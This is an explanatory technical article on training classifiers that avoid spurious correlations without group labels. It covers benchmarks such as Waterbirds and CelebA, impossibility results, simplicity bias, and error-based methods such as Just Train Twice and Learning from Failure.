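# Debiasing classifiers without group labels: methods that use only in-distribution validation data and their gains over standard training

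## What does it mean to debias a classifier without group labels?

Debiasing is the attempt to train a classifier to base its predictions on what defines a class rather than on features that merely accompany it in the training data. A classifier, now usually a neural network, sorts inputs such as photographs or online comments into a fixed set of classes, and it learns to do so from examples marked with the correct class. Photographs of cows tend to show grass and photographs of camels tend to show sand, so a network can classify most of them correctly from the ground alone, but it then fails on a cow on a beach. In a more serious case, cited by Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, networks for recognising pneumonia in chest X-rays relied on metal tokens specific to particular hospitals.

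A spurious attribute is a feature that correlates with the label in the training data but doesn't define the class. "Bias" in this literature usually means this correlation. It need not involve social prejudice, though the two overlap when the attribute is gender.

Almost everyone trains classifiers by empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which means choosing the network's weights θ so that the average loss over the training set is as small as possible:

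$$\hat\theta_{\text{ERM}} = \arg\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i)$$

Here x_i is a training input, y_i its class label, n the number of examples, and ℓ the loss, which grows as the prediction gets worse. Every example has the same weight, and no term in the formula depends on why a prediction is right. If grass appears with "cow" in 95% of the images, using the grass lowers the average loss. Networks also tend to learn easily computed features first (simplicity bias), which increases their reliance on the background when it is easier to recognise than the animal.

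### Waterbirds as a worked example

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built a dataset that isolates the problem. They cut birds out of an existing collection of photographs, pasted them onto new backgrounds, and set the task of classifying each one as a waterbird (such as a gull, pelican or mallard) or a landbird. Only the bird determines the class, so the background is a spurious attribute. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds appear against an ocean or a lake and 95% of the landbirds against a forest, while the other 5% of each class have the opposite background.

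A group is the set of all examples that share one class and one value of the spurious attribute, so Waterbirds has four. *Learning from Failure* (Nam, Cha and colleagues, 2020) calls an example bias-aligned if the unintended rule (here, "water means waterbird") classifies it correctly, and bias-conflicting if it doesn't. The table below gives the training counts and the accuracy of an imaginary classifier that looks only at the background. The last column gives the test accuracy that *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (Kumar, 2026) reports from a single run of a real network, a ResNet-50 pretrained on a large general collection of photographs and then trained by ERM.

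| Group | Training images | Type | Background-only rule | ERM network (test) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | bias-aligned | 100% | 99.7% |
| Landbird on water | 184 | bias-conflicting | 0% | 77.8% |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | bias-conflicting | 0% | 57.3% |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | bias-aligned | 100% | 93.6% |

The background-only rule classifies 3,498 + 1,057 = 4,555 of the 4,795 training images correctly, or 95.0%, and gets the other 240 wrong. Its average accuracy is high even though it uses no information about the birds. Kumar's network does use the bird, since it recognises more than half of the waterbirds on land, but its accuracy is 36 points lower for these birds than for waterbirds on water.

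This problem does not show up in training accuracy. Sagawa and colleagues trained ERM networks until they classified every Waterbirds training image correctly, yet test accuracy on the worst of the four groups was only 60.0%. The networks had fitted the 240 training images whose backgrounds don't match the bird, but had not learned a rule that works on new ones.

### Average, group-balanced and worst-group accuracy

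Write Acc_g for the accuracy on group g, n_g for the number of training examples in that group, K for the number of classes and L for the number of values the spurious attribute can take. Then:

$$\text{average accuracy} = \sum_g \frac{n_g}{n}\,\text{Acc}_g$$

$$\text{group-balanced accuracy} = \frac{1}{KL}\sum_g \text{Acc}_g$$

$$\text{worst-group accuracy} = \min_g \text{Acc}_g$$

The background-only rule scores 95.0%, 50% and 0% on these three measures. Kumar's ERM network scores 97.0%, 82.1% and 57.3%, calculated from its four test figures.

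Kumar also gives an overall accuracy of 85.8% for the same network, which is the share of test images it classified correctly. This figure differs from 97.0% because of the make-up of the test set. Sagawa and colleagues split each class evenly between the two backgrounds in the validation and test sets, because the small groups would otherwise have had too few images to measure accuracy reliably. They therefore weight the group accuracies by the training proportions when they report an average. Anyone comparing "average accuracy" across Waterbirds papers has to check whether each paper reports the weighted or the unweighted figure.

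*Group Robust Classification Without Any Group Information* (Tsirigotis, Monteiro and colleagues, 2023) interprets group-balanced accuracy as the expected accuracy on a test distribution where every combination of class and spurious attribute is equally common, while the images within each combination look as they did in training. The goal of debiasing is then to prepare a classifier for a change in the proportions of the groups, assuming no change in what, for example, a waterbird on land looks like. Worst-group accuracy is a stricter measure, and a noisier one when the worst group is small.

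Some papers report accuracy on the bias-conflicting test examples alone. On a dataset where each of K classes goes with its own one of K attribute values, simple arithmetic links this to the group-balanced figure:

$$\text{group-balanced} = \frac{1}{K}\,\text{Acc}_{\text{aligned}} + \left(1-\frac{1}{K}\right)\text{Acc}_{\text{conflicting}}$$

On a group-balanced test set, a classifier that uses only the spurious attribute therefore gets 50% accuracy with two classes but 10% with ten. Nam and colleagues used ERM to train a network on coloured digits, with ten classes and 1% of the training examples bias-conflicting. Its accuracy was 44.83% on the bias-conflicting test images and 50.34% on the group-balanced test set. The second figure is higher because a tenth of that test set is bias-aligned, and the network makes almost no mistakes on those images.

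### Levels of supervision

Group labels identify the spurious attribute of each example, and therefore its group. Debiasing methods differ in how many of these labels they need and in which data splits, so a method's score means little without this information.

| Level of supervision | Training data | Validation data |
|---|---|---|
| Group labels in training and validation | class and group labels | class and group labels |
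| Group labels in validation only | class labels | class and group labels |
| Out-of-distribution validation set | class labels | class labels, with the spurious correlation weaker or reversed |
| In-distribution data only | class labels | class labels, with the same bias as in training |

The validation set is the held-out data on which a developer compares versions of a model, such as versions trained with different learning rates, or the same network after five and after fifty passes through the training data. Kirichenko and colleagues observe that virtually all methods in this literature tune their settings on group-labelled data, including methods that train without group labels. Kumar describes one common way this happens. Many methods look for bias-conflicting examples early in training, and in practice developers use group-labelled validation data to decide how early.

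An out-of-distribution validation set helps even when its group labels aren't used. In *Gradient Extrapolation for Debiased Representation Learning*, Asaad, Shadaydeh and Denzler (2025) tested a method that infers groups from the errors of a first network. On CelebA, a dataset of faces whose validation set has the same bias as its training set, worst-group accuracy fell from 86.28% when they chose the model with group-labelled validation data to 74.24% when they chose it with class labels only. On Waterbirds it fell only from 90.21% to 89.88%. They attribute the smaller drop to the Waterbirds validation set, in which the groups are balanced within each class. A Waterbirds result that relies on the standard validation images therefore has out-of-distribution help, even if the paper reports using no group labels.

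Developers normally have only in-distribution data and class labels. Sagawa and colleagues note that in a typical application of their own dataset, the validation set would be a random split of the available training data and just as skewed. One reason developers lack group labels is that nobody can annotate an attribute that nobody has noticed. Nam and colleagues give the example of image networks that classify objects by texture rather than shape, which researchers established only by creating images with altered textures. Even when a bias is known, labelling it requires paying workers who understand it. Tsirigotis and colleagues add that annotators may be biased themselves, that privacy can make sensitive attributes unavailable, and that images have so many attributes that no realistic dataset could cover every combination.

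Researchers still use group labels on the test set, since they cannot compute worst-group accuracy without them. (BAR, an action-recognition dataset, has no such labels and uses a test set of untypical scenes instead.) Using test labels is fair as long as they serve only to evaluate a finished model, but this condition is easy to violate. Park, Chung and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Intrinsic Features for Debiasing via Investigating Class-Discerning Common Attributes*, use no group labels in training but report the best accuracy reached on the test set, averaged over five runs. Taken literally, this means they chose when to stop training based on the test set, which is free of the training bias.

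### The other benchmarks

CelebA is a dataset of celebrity photographs. The usual task is to classify hair as blond or not, and gender is the spurious attribute. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images (0.9%) show blond men. Roughly 14% show blond women, 44% show women with other hair, and 41% show men with other hair. Papers mostly report worst-group accuracy.

CivilComments is a dataset of online comments to be classified as toxic or neutral. The spurious attributes are mentions of eight identities: male, female, LGBT, black, white, Christian, Muslim and other religions. Pairing each identity with each class gives 16 groups, and the metric is the lowest accuracy among them. One comment can mention several identities, so the groups overlap and no single share of bias-conflicting examples describes the dataset.

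Colored MNIST is a standard set of handwritten digits, coloured so that each digit usually appears in its own colour in training. The class is the digit and the spurious attribute is the colour. Researchers choose the share of bias-conflicting examples, normally 0.5%, 1%, 2% or 5%, and report group-balanced accuracy.

Corrupted CIFAR-10 works the same way with small photographs of ten kinds of object. Each kind comes mostly with its own type of image corruption, which is the spurious attribute. The dataset has the same shares of bias-conflicting examples as Colored MNIST and uses the same metric.

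BFFHQ is a set of face photographs classified by age as "young" (10 to 29) or "old" (40 to 59). Gender is the spurious attribute, since most of the young people in the training set are women and most of the old people are men. Bias-conflicting images again make up 0.5% to 5% of the training set, and 0.5% is a common choice. The score is normally the accuracy on bias-conflicting test images, so a classifier that used only gender would get 0%.

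### Group DRO and DFR as yardsticks

To judge a method that does without group labels, it helps to know what the labels would buy. Group DRO (distributionally robust optimisation), the method of Sagawa and colleagues, replaces the average in the ERM formula with a maximum over groups:

$$\hat\theta_{\text{DRO}} = \arg\min_\theta \; \max_g \; \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i)$$

The algorithm keeps a weight for each group, raises the weights of groups with high loss, and scales each network update by the weight of the example's group. It needs a group label for every training example.

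Group DRO also works only if the network is kept from fitting the training data perfectly. A network that fits every training image has almost no loss in any group, which leaves no worst group to improve. On CelebA, such networks reached 41.1% worst-group accuracy with both Group DRO and ERM. When Sagawa and colleagues prevented the perfect fit with a much stronger penalty on large weights, Group DRO reached 86.7% and ERM 37.8%.

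Kirichenko and colleagues trained an ordinary ERM network on Waterbirds-style data and measured 73.8% worst-group accuracy. When they replaced the test backgrounds with plain grey, the same network scored 93.7%, close to the 94.7% of a network trained on data without the correlation between bird and background. So the network had learned to recognise the birds, but its final layer gave the background too much weight. Their method, deep feature reweighting (DFR), therefore keeps the ERM network's features and replaces the final linear layer with one fitted on a small set with equal numbers from every group. They build this set from the validation data by keeping all of the smallest group and randomly cutting the others down to its size, and they average ten such fits. DFR needs group labels for the validation set but not for training the features.

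The table gives the figures that Kirichenko and colleagues report, with worst-group accuracy first and average accuracy, weighted by training proportions, in brackets.

| Method | Group labels used | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | none | 74.9% (98.1%) | 46.9% (95.3%) | 55.6% (92.1%) |
| Group DRO | training and validation | 91.4% (93.5%) | 88.9% (92.9%) | 69.9% (88.9%) |
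| DFR | validation, for tuning and for fitting the last layer | 92.9% (94.2%) | 88.3% (91.3%) | 70.1% (87.2%) |

The better of the two reference points beats ERM by 18 points on Waterbirds, 42 on CelebA and 14.5 on CivilComments. Average accuracy drops by a few points in every case, which is expected because the background does help on data with the training proportions.

These distances are less reliable than they look, mainly because ERM results vary between papers. ERM's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds is 74.9% here, 60.0% in the run by Sagawa and colleagues that fitted every training image, and 57.3% in Kumar's, all with the same type of network. That spread is nearly as wide as the gap between ERM and DFR, so a method's gain over ERM depends heavily on which ERM result it is compared with. Group DRO is not always a demanding standard either. On Colored MNIST with 1% bias-conflicting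 examples, Asaad and colleagues list it at 68.78% group-balanced accuracy, against 84.36% for simply drawing equally from every group during training, which also uses group labels on the training data.

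## Can biased data alone show which feature is spurious?

Biased data alone generally can't show which feature is spurious. Suppose every training photograph labelled "bird" shows a bird shape and a blue sky, and no other photograph shows either. A classifier that detects the shape then makes the same predictions on the training data as one that detects the sky. Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2021), in *Evading the Simplicity Bias*, use this example to argue that such data lack the information needed to prefer one feature over the other. They make the same point about BAR, whose training images pair each of six activities with a typical place, such as climbing with rock. The same images and labels could just as well be used for a task of recognising the places.

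Researchers call this problem underspecification. Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, define it as the existence of several models that are equally accurate on data like the training data but differ in other ways, such as out-of-distribution accuracy. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) reports underspecification in every application it examines, including medical imaging, language processing and prediction from health records.

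The bird example is extreme because the two features never disagree. Even when they do disagree, the true feature may not be the one that predicts the label better. *FiLoRA* (2026) ranks features by how much information they carry about the label and finds that several of the top-ranked ones are mostly spurious.

### Two worlds with the same data

Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) prove a formal version of this in *ZIN*. They assume that the training data come from several environments, such as different places or periods, and that nobody recorded which example came from which. An invariant feature is a direct cause of the label, so its relation to the label is the same in every environment, while a spurious feature's relation to the label can change.

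Their example has two classes of coloured digits, and a digit's shape and colour each predict its label imperfectly. The table shows their probabilities as counts out of 800 images, collected in two batches of 400.

| Features that match the label | World A, batch 1 | World A, batch 2 | World B, batch 1 | World B, batch 2 | Total in either world |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape and colour | 240 | 270 | 272 | 238 | 510 |
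| Shape only | 60 | 30 | 48 | 42 | 90 |
| Colour only | 80 | 90 | 68 | 102 | 170 |
| Neither | 20 | 10 | 12 | 18 | 30 |

In world A, shape matches the label in 300 images of each batch, while colour matches it in 320 images of the first batch and 360 of the second. Shape is therefore the invariant feature and colour the spurious one. In world B, colour matches the label in 340 images of each batch, while shape matches it in 320 images of the first and 280 of the second, so colour is invariant and shape is spurious. Only someone who knows which batch each image came from can tell the two worlds apart, because the totals across the pooled 800 images are the same in both. Collecting more images of the same kind doesn't help, and neither does an in-distribution validation set, which is another sample from the same pool.

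The theorem covers more than this example. Let P(X, Y) be the distribution of inputs and labels pooled over the environments, with invariant features X_v and spurious features X_s. Then there is another pair of invariant and spurious features, X_v′ and X_s′, which generates exactly the same P(X, Y) and for which

$$X_v' \neq X_v \quad\text{and}\quad X_v' \cap X_s \neq \emptyset$$

Two accounts fit the biased data equally well, and a feature that is spurious in one is invariant in the other. A method that uses only inputs and labels must therefore rely on something other than the data to choose between them.

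Lin and colleagues also built an image dataset for each world and trained networks on them. The spurious feature matched the label in only 10% of the test images. The table gives test accuracy.

| Method | Environment labels in training | World A (shape is right) | World B (colour is right) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | no | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| Learning from Failure | no | 21.2% | 74.2% |
| EIIL | no | 67.2% | 17.8% |
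| IRM | yes | 66.4% | 84.7% |
| ERM on the right feature alone | no, but the right feature is known | 72.1% | 85.0% |

IRM (invariant risk minimisation) looks for features on which the same classifier is best in every environment. EIIL (environment inference for invariant learning) does something similar without environment labels. It trains an ERM network as a biased reference model, uses its predictions to split the data into two inferred environments, and then learns features invariant across them.

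Colour is the better predictor in both pooled datasets, and EIIL relies on shape in both. It scores 53 points above ERM in world A and 62 below it in world B. A paper that reported only world A would make EIIL look as good as IRM, which has the environment labels.

### What extra information is enough?

Lin and colleagues show that a recorded side variable Z, such as the time or place of each photograph, can replace environment labels. Their method learns a function ρ that sorts the examples into environments according to Z. Write H(Y | X) for the uncertainty about the label that remains once X is known. Z has to meet two conditions:

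$$H(Y \mid X_v, \rho(Z)) = H(Y \mid X_v) \quad \text{for every } \rho$$

$$H(Y \mid X_s^k) - H(Y \mid X_s^k, \rho(Z)) \geq C > 0 \quad \text{for each spurious feature } X_s^k \text{ and some } \rho$$

The first condition means that Z gives no further information about the label once the invariant features are known. The second means that, for every spurious feature, the data can be split by Z so that the feature's relation to the label differs between the parts. Given some technical assumptions, the method finds the invariant features if both conditions hold, and it fails if either is broken.

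The first condition also rules out computing the split freely from the training inputs and labels. Such a split can carry information about the label, which makes even an invariant feature look unstable. Lin and colleagues count EIIL's split as an example.

How much a side variable Z helps depends on what it contains. In a CelebA test, models had to recognise smiling, with gender as the spurious attribute. ERM reached 47.6% accuracy in the worst test environment. The new method, which had no gender labels, also reached 47.6% when Z was one other facial annotation, but it reached 67.3% when Z contained seven, including youth and eyeglasses. IRM with gender labels reached 75.0%.

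Tan, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Invariant Learning without Domain Information*, avoid having to record Z separately by searching the input for variables that are statistically independent of the label. Such variables meet the first condition if the data follow a causal graph and every independence in the data reflects the structure of that graph. If these variables also reveal the instability of every spurious feature, their theorem guarantees that the method finds the invariant features. This doesn't contradict the impossibility result, because the theorem adds assumptions about the causal graph and about what the input contains, and a photograph may not contain a suitable variable.

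A second impossibility result concerns inputs that are graphs, such as molecules. *Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?* (Chen, Bian and colleagues, 2023) describes a true feature that matches the label 80% of the time in both of two environments, and a spurious feature that matches it 90% of the time in one and 70% in the other. Once the environments are pooled, both features match the label 80% of the time. Swapping them would leave the pooled data distribution unchanged, so that data alone cannot show which feature is spurious.

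Chen and colleagues propose two assumptions to exclude such cases. The first is that the relation between each spurious feature and the label varies across the training environments. The second is that the true and spurious features are not equally strongly associated with the label in any environment. They argue that these assumptions also resolve the counterexample of Lin and colleagues, but worlds A and B both satisfy them. Colour is the stronger feature in all four batches, although it is spurious in one world and invariant in the other. A method therefore still needs information about whether the stronger feature is the spurious one. Chen and colleagues supply this information through an assistant model, which has to be sensitive to the changes between environments.

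Environment labels don't help either if the correlation is equally strong in every environment. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) prove this for a linear model with Gaussian data in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, showing that no number of samples is then enough to identify the invariant features. They also show that even identifiable features may be infeasible to find. If a certain sparse-recovery problem is as hard as they assume, then on some datasets an exhaustive search could find the invariant feature from a manageable number of examples, but no algorithm with a feasible (polynomial) running time could. This is a worst-case result and may not apply to ordinary photographs.

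Waterbirds pairs birds with matching backgrounds at a single fixed rate of 95% and includes no side variable. Methods that improve on ERM there without group labels must therefore rely on assumptions about the spurious feature or the network.

### Do networks learn the spurious feature first?

The most common assumption is that a network learns the spurious feature before the true one, or instead of it. If so, a first network's mistakes help identify the examples that break the correlation. The main evidence for this assumption comes from experiments on simplicity bias.

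Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, made collages by stacking a handwritten digit from MNIST on top of a photograph from CIFAR-10. Every image in one class combined a zero with a car, and every image in the other combined a one with a truck, so either half was enough to determine the class. They trained four standard image networks on 50,000 of these collages, then randomised one half of each test image so that it was unrelated to the label.

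Accuracy stayed at 100% when the photographs were randomised but fell to chance (50%) when the digits were. The networks had not used the photographs at all, although one of the four reached 95.4% when classifying the photographs alone. Longer training doesn't seem to change this. *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (2024) repeats the collage test and finds no rise in out-of-distribution accuracy in the later stages of training.

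Shah and colleagues define a feature's simplicity as the smallest number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to classify as accurately as that feature allows. In one of their artificial datasets, the simple feature needs one piece, while each complex feature needs six because the two classes alternate in seven bands. They added noise to the simple feature so that it could predict at most 95% of the labels, but left the complex features perfectly predictive. The networks still relied on the simple feature alone and reached about 95% accuracy on test data. When the simple feature was absent, the same kinds of network learned the complex ones and reached 100%. Simplicity bias can therefore make a network rely on a simple feature even when it could learn a more predictive one.

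Teney and colleagues extended the collages to four blocks by adding house-number digits (SVHN) and pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST). Each test set keeps one block informative and randomises the other three. The last two rows show the best of 32 small networks on each test set, so selecting the network requires test labels.

| Training | MNIST | SVHN | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
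| Only the tested block is informative in training | 99.7% | 89.7% | 77.4% | 68.7% |
| 32 ERM networks with different random seeds | 99.7% | 50.0% | 51.2% | 50.1% |
| 32 networks with a penalty for similarity | 95.6% | 81.8% | 69.2% | 61.1% |

These experiments show that networks tend to rely on the simplest predictive feature, but not that this feature is spurious. Shah and colleagues propose that only as a hypothesis. It is plausible for many tasks, and Teney and colleagues argue that it becomes more likely as tasks get harder, because more misleading patterns are then simpler than the true one. But they also say that such rules of thumb depend on the task.

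The method in *Overcoming Simplicity Bias in Deep Networks using a Feature Sieve* (Tiwari and Shenoy, 2023) erases easily computed features from a network's early layers. Tiwari and Shenoy concede that on some datasets a simple feature may be the best and least biased one. World B is such a case if colour is easier to learn than shape. A method that suppresses whatever the network learns first would then remove colour, the correct feature.

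The assumption can also fail by degrees. Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification*, state it formally for two classes: the first network's prediction equals the spurious attribute except in a small share ε of cases. If a share ρ of the examples is bias-aligned, the bias-conflicting share of the network's errors is

$$\frac{(1-\epsilon)(1-\rho)}{\epsilon\rho + (1-\epsilon)(1-\rho)}$$

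With ρ = 0.95, as in Waterbirds, and ε = 0.02, bias-conflicting examples make up 72% of the errors, compared with 5% of the whole dataset. With ε = 0.2, their share of the errors drops to 17%, and most of the errors are ordinary mistakes on bias-aligned examples.

Real networks often mix the features. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports that the labelling a network learns most readily can differ from the one given by the spurious feature alone, because the network also uses some of the true feature. The assumption that networks don't mix the features is still often good enough to be useful. *Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation* (2024) finds that in most cases the environments EIIL infers differ significantly in their share of minority-group examples.

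### Other assumptions that methods rely on

Many methods also need some bias-conflicting training examples, since they work by giving those examples more weight. Waterbirds has 240 of them. According to Tiwari and Shenoy, BAR has none in its training set. The collages have none either, so these methods have no such examples to upweight in either case.

Such examples are not sufficient either. Shape and colour disagree in 260 of the 800 images in the table of two worlds, yet the two worlds remain indistinguishable. Waterbirds has an additional clue, because the bird always matches the label and the background matches it only 95% of the time. A rule based on the bird can therefore fit every training image, unlike a rule based on the background. This clue is weak in practice, since a network can memorise the exceptions, as the ERM networks of Sagawa and colleagues did. It disappears when the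 labels are noisy, as in worlds A and B.

Another assumption is that a pretrained network already represents the true feature separately from the spurious one, so only the final classifier needs correcting. The grey-background test by Kirichenko and colleagues supports this for Waterbirds. Teney and colleagues rely on it in their BAR experiments, where they train small classifiers on top of a frozen pretrained network. These classifiers can use only what the network already represents.

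The assumption is less safe for features learned from the biased data. *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* finds signs that a network can lose its more complex features if the simple ones are enough to classify the training set. Refitting the last layer would not recover the lost features. Even well-separated features don't show which of them is spurious. In *FiLoRA*'s experiments, the classes were almost as easy to separate with only the spurious features as with only the true ones.

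The last assumption is that a sufficiently varied set of models contains a good one. These methods train many classifiers on the same data and penalise similarity between them, as in the bottom row of the collage table. In that experiment, each of the four blocks was learned by some networks, but the best network for the CIFAR-10 photographs was still almost 8 points below what the same architecture could reach.

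Teney and colleagues do not guarantee that their set of models will include a robust one. With too few models, each may combine true and spurious features, and with too many, the true solution may be split between several of them. Even if the set includes a robust model, no one can identify it from the biased data alone, so choosing it requires other information.

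## How are the examples that break the correlation found?

Most methods train a biased reference model on the class labels and look for the training examples it gets wrong. If the model classifies Waterbirds images by their background, its errors will mainly be waterbirds on land and landbirds on water.

Researchers who have group labels can afterwards measure the recall and precision of the flagged set. Recall is the share of all bias-conflicting examples that the method flags. Precision is the share of flagged examples that are bias-conflicting. Flagging all 4,795 Waterbirds training images would give 100% recall but only 5% precision.

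### Why the errors of a biased model are informative

The precision of such a set follows from the formula by Garg and colleagues given earlier, where ε is the probability that the first model's prediction departs from the spurious attribute and ρ is the bias-aligned share of the examples. They derive it from two kinds of error:

- In a bias-aligned example the attribute points to the correct class, so the model errs only when it departs from the attribute. This has probability ε, and such errors make up a share ερ of the dataset.
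- In a bias-conflicting example the attribute points to the wrong class, so the model errs whenever it follows the attribute. This has probability 1 − ε, and such errors make up a share (1 − ε)(1 − ρ) of the dataset.

Dividing the second share by the sum of both gives the formula, and so the precision.

The table gives the result for the bias of Waterbirds (ρ = 0.95) and for the most common version of BFFHQ (ρ = 0.995).

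| ε | Recall | Precision, ρ = 0.95 | Precision, ρ = 0.995 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.02 | 98% | 72% | 20% |
| 0.05 | 95% | 50% | 9% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 32% | 4% |
| 0.2 | 80% | 17% | 2% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 5% | 0.5% |

Precision falls much faster than recall because bias-aligned examples far outnumber bias-conflicting ones. With ρ = 0.95 the ratio is 19 to 1, so a 5% error rate on bias-aligned examples produces as many errors as a 95% error rate on bias-conflicting ones.

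This is why it matters when training stops. An untrained network guesses, which puts ε near 0.5 and makes its errors useless. As it learns the background, ε falls and precision rises. If training goes on, the network also fits the bias-conflicting images, either by recognising the birds or by memorising the pictures. The formula doesn't cover this late stage, because it uses the same ε for both kinds of example. With R for the error rate on bias-conflicting examples (the recall) and F for the error rate on bias-aligned ones, the general version is

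$$\text{precision} = \frac{R(1-\rho)}{R(1-\rho) + F\rho}$$

A network that has fitted everything has F = 0 but also R = 0, so there are no errors left to use.

Garg and colleagues stop training their first model after only one to three passes through the data. Starting from that model's errors, they then train a branching network to send each image to an "easy" or a "hard" branch of its class. After one round, the hard branches received 82.2% of the landbirds on water and 74.4% of the waterbirds on land. The easy branches received 92.3% of the landbirds on land and 89.5% of the waterbirds on water.

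### High loss under a deliberately biased model

Much of this work began with Learning from Failure. Nam and colleagues first examined when a correlation does harm by swapping the roles of digit and colour in Colored MNIST. With colour as the spurious attribute, the correlation cut group-balanced accuracy from 96.41% to the 50.34% reported earlier. When they trained a network to recognise colours instead, with the digit as the spurious attribute, accuracy fell only from 100% to 99.97%. The correlation did harm only when the spurious attribute was easier to learn than the target.

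The loss curves differed in the same way. In the harmful case, the loss on bias-aligned examples quickly fell to near zero, while the loss on bias-conflicting examples rose before falling. In the harmless case, the two curves were almost indistinguishable. So when the spurious attribute is hard to learn, the loss doesn't reveal which examples are bias-conflicting, but there is also little bias to correct.

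Nam and colleagues widen the gap by training the reference model with generalised cross-entropy. If p_y is the probability that the network gives to the correct class, this loss is

$$\text{GCE} = \frac{1 - p_y^{\,q}}{q}, \qquad \frac{\partial\,\text{GCE}}{\partial\theta} = p_y^{\,q}\,\frac{\partial\,\text{CE}}{\partial\theta}$$

where CE = −log p_y is the ordinary cross-entropy loss and q is a setting between 0 and 1. As q approaches 0, the two losses become the same. The gradient on the right shows what q does: it shrinks the influence of examples on which the network is doing badly. With the usual value of q = 0.7, an example with p_y = 0.9 keeps 93% of its influence on the weights, and one with p_y = 0.1 keeps only 20%. Whatever the network learned first therefore becomes more entrenched.

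A second network, the one meant for use, trains at the same time. Each example's weight in its loss is the relative difficulty

$$W(x) = \frac{\text{CE}(f_B(x), y)}{\text{CE}(f_B(x), y) + \text{CE}(f_D(x), y)}$$

where f_B is the biased network and f_D the second one. Suppose f_B gives the correct class of a waterbird on land a probability of 0.05, and f_D gives it 0.5. The losses are 3.00 and 0.69, and the weight is 0.81. For a waterbird on water with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.8, the weight is 0.04. The signal is graded, so nobody has to decide how high a loss counts as a detection.

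Ahn, Kim and Yun (2022), in *Mitigating Dataset Bias by Using Per-Sample Gradient*, keep the biased network but replace the loss with the size of its gradient. They train the biased network to the end, compute for each example the gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the last layer's weights θ_fc, and draw examples for the second training in proportion to its length:

$$h(x_i, y_i) = \frac{\lVert \nabla_{\theta_{fc}} \text{CE}(x_i, y_i) \rVert_2}{\sum_j \lVert \nabla_{\theta_{fc}} \text{CE}(x_j, y_j) \rVert_2}$$

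For a linear last layer without a bias term, the length of this gradient is the length of the prediction error (predicted probabilities minus the correct answer) times the length of the example's feature vector. The signal therefore contains some information about the features that the loss lacks. If the feature vectors in the example above were equally long, the waterbird on land would be 95 times as likely to be drawn as the waterbird on water.

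### Errors of an early-stopped model

Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, dropped the special loss. They train an ordinary ERM network for T passes through the data, and their error set consists of the training examples that it misclassifies at that point:

$$E = \{(x_i, y_i) : \hat f_{id}(x_i) \neq y_i\}$$

Liu and colleagues checked how well E captures the worst group, the group on which ERM has the lowest test accuracy. MultiNLI consists of sentence pairs, and the task is to classify whether the second sentence contradicts the first, follows from it, or does neither. The spurious attribute is the presence of a negation word in the second sentence. Liu and colleagues chose T and the other settings using group-labelled validation data, so these figures measure how well the signal works when group labels are available for tuning.

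| Dataset | Worst group's share of training data | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 1.2% | 87.5% | 19.1% |
| CelebA | 0.9% | 94.7% | 9.4% |
| MultiNLI | 1.0% | 67.1% | 2.2% |
| CivilComments | 0.9% | 96.9% | 7.8% |

Precision looks poor here partly because it counts only one group. Liu and colleagues also report how much more common each Waterbirds group is in the error set than in the training data. These ratios and the group sizes imply an error set of roughly 257 images, with the following composition.

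| Group | Enrichment | Approximate share of the error set | Approximate share of the group flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 0.02× | 1% | 0.1% |
| Landbird on water | 6.97× | 27% | 37% |
| Waterbird on land | 15.92× | 19% | 88% |
| Waterbird on water | 2.40× | 53% | 13% |

For both bias-conflicting groups together, recall is about 49% and precision about 46%. More than half of the error set is waterbirds on water, where the background predicts the correct label. Liu and colleagues suspect that class imbalance is the cause, since only 23% of the training images show waterbirds and a half-trained network therefore tends to predict "landbird". Garg and colleagues' formula leaves out this effect because it assumes the same error rate in both classes.

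These false positives were useful. Removing the waterbirds on water from the error set lowered worst-group accuracy after the second training from 86.7% to 80.7%, presumably because giving them more weight also makes the classes more balanced.

The result depends on T, the number of passes in the first stage. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was high with 40 to 60 passes and lower with fewer or more. Another experiment suggests that keeping the error set fixed also matters. When Liu and colleagues recomputed it from the second model's errors every 10 passes, worst-group accuracy was 77.1%, compared with 88.6% when they did so every 50 passes. As the second model improves on the bias-conflicting examples, its errors become less useful for finding them.

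Later methods mostly kept this idea but changed how they limit the first model, for example by using a very small network or a strong penalty on large weights. In *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation Requires Preciser Group Inference*, Han and Zou (2024) train a classifier for the spurious attribute itself, but in their ablations they still use validation group labels to decide when to stop training.

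### Clusters in feature space and violations of invariance

GEORGE, a method from 2020, uses an ERM network's features instead of its errors. It trains the network, computes features for each training image, and clusters the images within each class by those features. Each cluster becomes a pseudo-group. If the network represents water and land differently, waterbirds on water and waterbirds on land should end up in different clusters even when the network classifies both correctly.

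This allows a class to have more than two clusters and doesn't require stopping the ERM network's training at a particular moment. But the clusters follow whatever varies most among the features, whether or not it affects the prediction. That may be the background, or the bird's pose or species.

Two successors address this differently. ExMap clusters heat maps that show which parts of an image contributed to the network's decision. Heat maps for images classified by their background should look alike. SPARE clusters the network's outputs after the first one or two passes over the training data, when they still mostly reflect the spurious attribute.

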